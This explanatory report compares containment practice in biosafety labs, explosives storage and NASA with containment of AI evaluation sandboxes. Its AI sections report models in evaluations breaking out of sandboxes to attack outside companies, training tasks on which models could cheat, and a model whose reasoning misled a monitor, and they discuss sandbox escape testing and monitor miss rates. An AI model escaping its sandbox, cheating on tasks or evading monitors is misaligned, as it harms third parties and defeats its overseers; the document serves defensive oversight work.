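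NASA's staff did halt flights to repair clearly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct. But the safety staff relied on the engineers' own analysis, and on the parent organisation for money and authority. An outside panel was independent but inspected infrequently. After Challenger, NASA set up a new safety office, yet the safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Vaughan's evidence comes from two disasters, so it can't show how often organisations accept a warning sign and come to no harm.

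Anthropic had a similar problem with the tasks on which it trains its models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing these tasks faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks, such as those on which a model could cheat, and a person had to judge each flag. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer. In April Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks. These were training faults, not gaps in a barrier, but staff can come to accept containment alerts in the same way. In June, OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after a containment alert.

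### Testing physical barriers

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold especially dangerous microbes and toxins. Its *BSL-3/ABSL-3 and BSL-4/ABSL-4 Verification* lists the tests these laboratories must carry out. The table shows the main tests at biosafety level 3.

| Check | How often | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation when a fan fails, when the power fails and when it returns | Before opening, and after a major change or problem | No laboratory air leaves the containment area |
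| Exhaust filters, if the laboratory has them | Every year | The filter stops at least 99.97% of test particles and has no leaks |
| Direction of airflow | Every year | Air visibly moves inwards |
| Waste treatment | Every year, with a record of each cycle | Each load reaches the required temperature for the required time before discharge |
| Walls, floors and openings for pipes | Every year | Staff find no unsealed gaps, or repair them |
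| Alarms | Every year | Each alarm works as specified |

The 99.97% test measures the filter as a whole, so it can miss a small leak. Suppose the filter material lets through 0.01% of particles and a pinhole lets through another 0.01%. The total is within the 0.03% limit, so the filter passes. A technician can still find the pinhole in a separate scan, by moving a probe across the filter's surface, and must then patch or replace the filter.

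Level 4 laboratories must repeat the ventilation tests every 365 days. Level 3 laboratories have to repeat the failure test only if someone makes a major change or notices a major problem. The Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL-3/ABSL-3 Verification Process and Requirements* (2023) counts new fans, repaired control wiring and reprogrammed building controls as major changes. But a damper can gradually start to stick without anyone noticing, so a level 3 laboratory might pass its yearly airflow check and still leak in the next power cut. If the laboratory shares a building with a production operation, a yearly failure test is worth doing even though the rules don't require one.

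A pass can also hide a gradual decline. Federal Select Agent Program inspectors answer each checklist item with yes, no or not applicable, and have a space for comments. Suppose a laboratory has to stay at least 75 pascals below the outside pressure, and its yearly readings are 95, 90, 84 and 78. It has passed four times but will probably fail next year. Staff who keep the readings as well as the answers can repair the seals before then.

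Drains need their own inspection, because a treatment plant can work properly while the pipe leading to it leaks, as it did at Pirbright. A crew can send a camera through the pipe to look for cracks, roots and open joints. They can then plug both ends, fill the pipe with water and see whether the level falls. They should repeat the inspection if builders start digging or driving heavy vehicles above the pipe.

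A distance that was safe can become too short even if nobody moves the explosive. Under the US military's formula for blast alone, 1,000 lb of bare explosive in the open must be at least 400 ft from an inhabited building. If someone puts an office 300 ft away, the site can keep only about 420 lb. If the quantity grows to 2,000 lb, the required distance rises to about 504 ft. The site should re-survey its distances before adding a building or more explosive, and once a year to catch changes that nobody reported.

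Drills test people as well as equipment. Staff might switch off an exhaust fan while the laboratory holds no live microbes, then record the pressure, which alarms sound and how long people take to leave. The Federal Select Agent Program encourages laboratories to keep readings from drills and real failures, so staff can compare one drill with the next.

### Testing a digital boundary

The equivalent test for a sandbox is to try to get out. Before each evaluation, a script inside the sandbox can try to open an outside website, contact the package server and log in to a deployment machine. Every attempt should fail. Staff should then repeat the attempts from a machine that is allowed to make these connections. If they fail there too, the website or server may be down, and the earlier failures are not evidence that the sandbox works.

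A script tests only the escape routes its writer thought of, so Anthropic asks outside evaluators to have the model under test look for others. The model first studies the sandbox's settings for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the sandbox stays disconnected from the internet, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic advises evaluators to test at length, because one failed attempt is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure when the evaluation may give the model thousands more chances.

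A test before the run can't catch a change that someone makes during it. Every few minutes, a program can compare the actual network rules, permissions and shared folders with the approved settings, and alert someone who can't edit the actual or approved settings. Staff can test this alarm by making a harmless unapproved change and timing the response. Irregular recommends revalidating evaluations before each run because new websites keep appearing, and a domain name that nobody owned last month may now belong to a real company.

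The people who built a boundary may all share a mistaken belief about it, which is a reason to bring in outside auditors. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-like access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that six METR staff will have this access. Anthropic's employees can share almost anything with them except users' data, legal material and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its analysis, but can ask it to remove information in categories set beforehand.

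Anthropic's outside evaluators may not own its shares or take its funding, which avoids one of the weaknesses Vaughan found at NASA. The six of them can't read everything, however. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicted that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He suggested treating the arrangement as a pilot.

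Auditors with this much access also become targets. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they got no sensitive information.

### How many past runs to check

Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A sample works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. In Anthropic's first review, 6 of 141,006 runs had broken into outside systems. If a reviewer had picked n runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been approximately:

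1 − (1 − n/141,006)^6

| Runs checked | Share of all runs | Chance of including at least one of the six |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 36% |
| 15,400 | 11% | 50% |
| 55,400 | 39% | 95% |

Even the largest of these samples would probably have missed at least one incident. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, and the other two each affected a different one. A check of 55,400 runs would have had only about a 13% chance of including a run from each of the three incidents.

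Reviewers can improve their odds of finding a breach by choosing runs that look risky. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so reviewers who sampled the longest runs might have found one sooner. But nobody knew this pattern beforehand, and the next breach could happen in a short run.

Rare breaches therefore call for automated screening of every run. Suppose a program catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. With Anthropic's figures, it would catch an average of 5.4 of the six breaches and raise about 1,410 false alarms, so about 1 flag in 260 would be real. A reviewer who has closed 200 false alarms in a row may close the real one too, so reviewers should have to record a cause for each alarm they close.

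The program's misses may also share a cause, so if it fails to recognise one attack on a company, it may miss three similar ones. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. This is another reason to also screen network records.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of the company's 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. One person reading those at one minute each would need about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them in the second stage. The search found all four known incidents again. That result is encouraging, but a model that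 reviews the work of related models may miss the same problems they do.

A screen will miss a breach if it doesn't receive the transcript that contains it. Anthropic's first review missed the January incident because it left out a whole set of transcripts, a gap that staff discovered while collecting records for METR. A developer can check for such gaps by comparing the number of transcripts with the number of runs in its computing bills.

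Staff can estimate what share of breaches a screen catches by planting invented breaches among real transcripts. If the screen finds 45 out of 50, the best estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. The estimate applies only to breaches like the planted ones.

### Records and contracts with outside evaluators

When a contractor runs the tests, the developer may not have the records it needs to check them. A commentary in SC Media argues that the contract should give the developer two rights. The contractor would have to report any serious defect in the systems used for the developer's tests, even if it found the defect during another customer's test. The developer could also ask which of its past runs the defect affected. The commentary is one person's opinion and doesn't say how many contracts already include these rights. But the first right would have been useful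 to Irregular's customers, because a single test scenario affected several of them.

The second right is useful only if the evaluator has kept a configuration record for each run. The commentary recommends that the record also show the date, where the evidence is stored and whether the run shared systems with other customers. The evaluator could then send each customer a list of that customer's affected runs without revealing anyone else's.

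The evaluator should also record the result of the escape test before each run, because a record of the intended setting would have wrongly listed Irregular's machines as offline.

The contract should say how long the evaluator keeps these records. The January incident came to light about seven months later, so logs kept for only 90 days would already have been deleted. A year seems a sensible minimum for hacking tests, though the evaluator then has to protect a year's worth of records describing attack methods.

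The evaluator may also need to demand records from the developer, which often holds the transcripts. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share them. The practices Anthropic asks its evaluators to follow cover isolation, checks before a run, limits and monitoring, but don't mention reviews of past runs. The owner of a system that an agent attacks has no contract with the developer or the evaluator and may not know about the attack, so the contract between the two companies should say who will tell the owner and by when.

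### Signs that separation is failing

Any of these is a reason to test the boundary again:

- network traffic, pressure changes or waste flows that nobody can explain;
- temporary connections, passwords or buildings that remain after the work that needed them;
- alerts that staff closed without recording a cause;
- test results that still pass but get worse each time;
- limits that managers raised because something had exceeded them;
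- drawings or configuration records that don't match what is there;
- tests that staff postponed to meet a production date;
- a monitor that has gone quiet and that nobody has tested recently.
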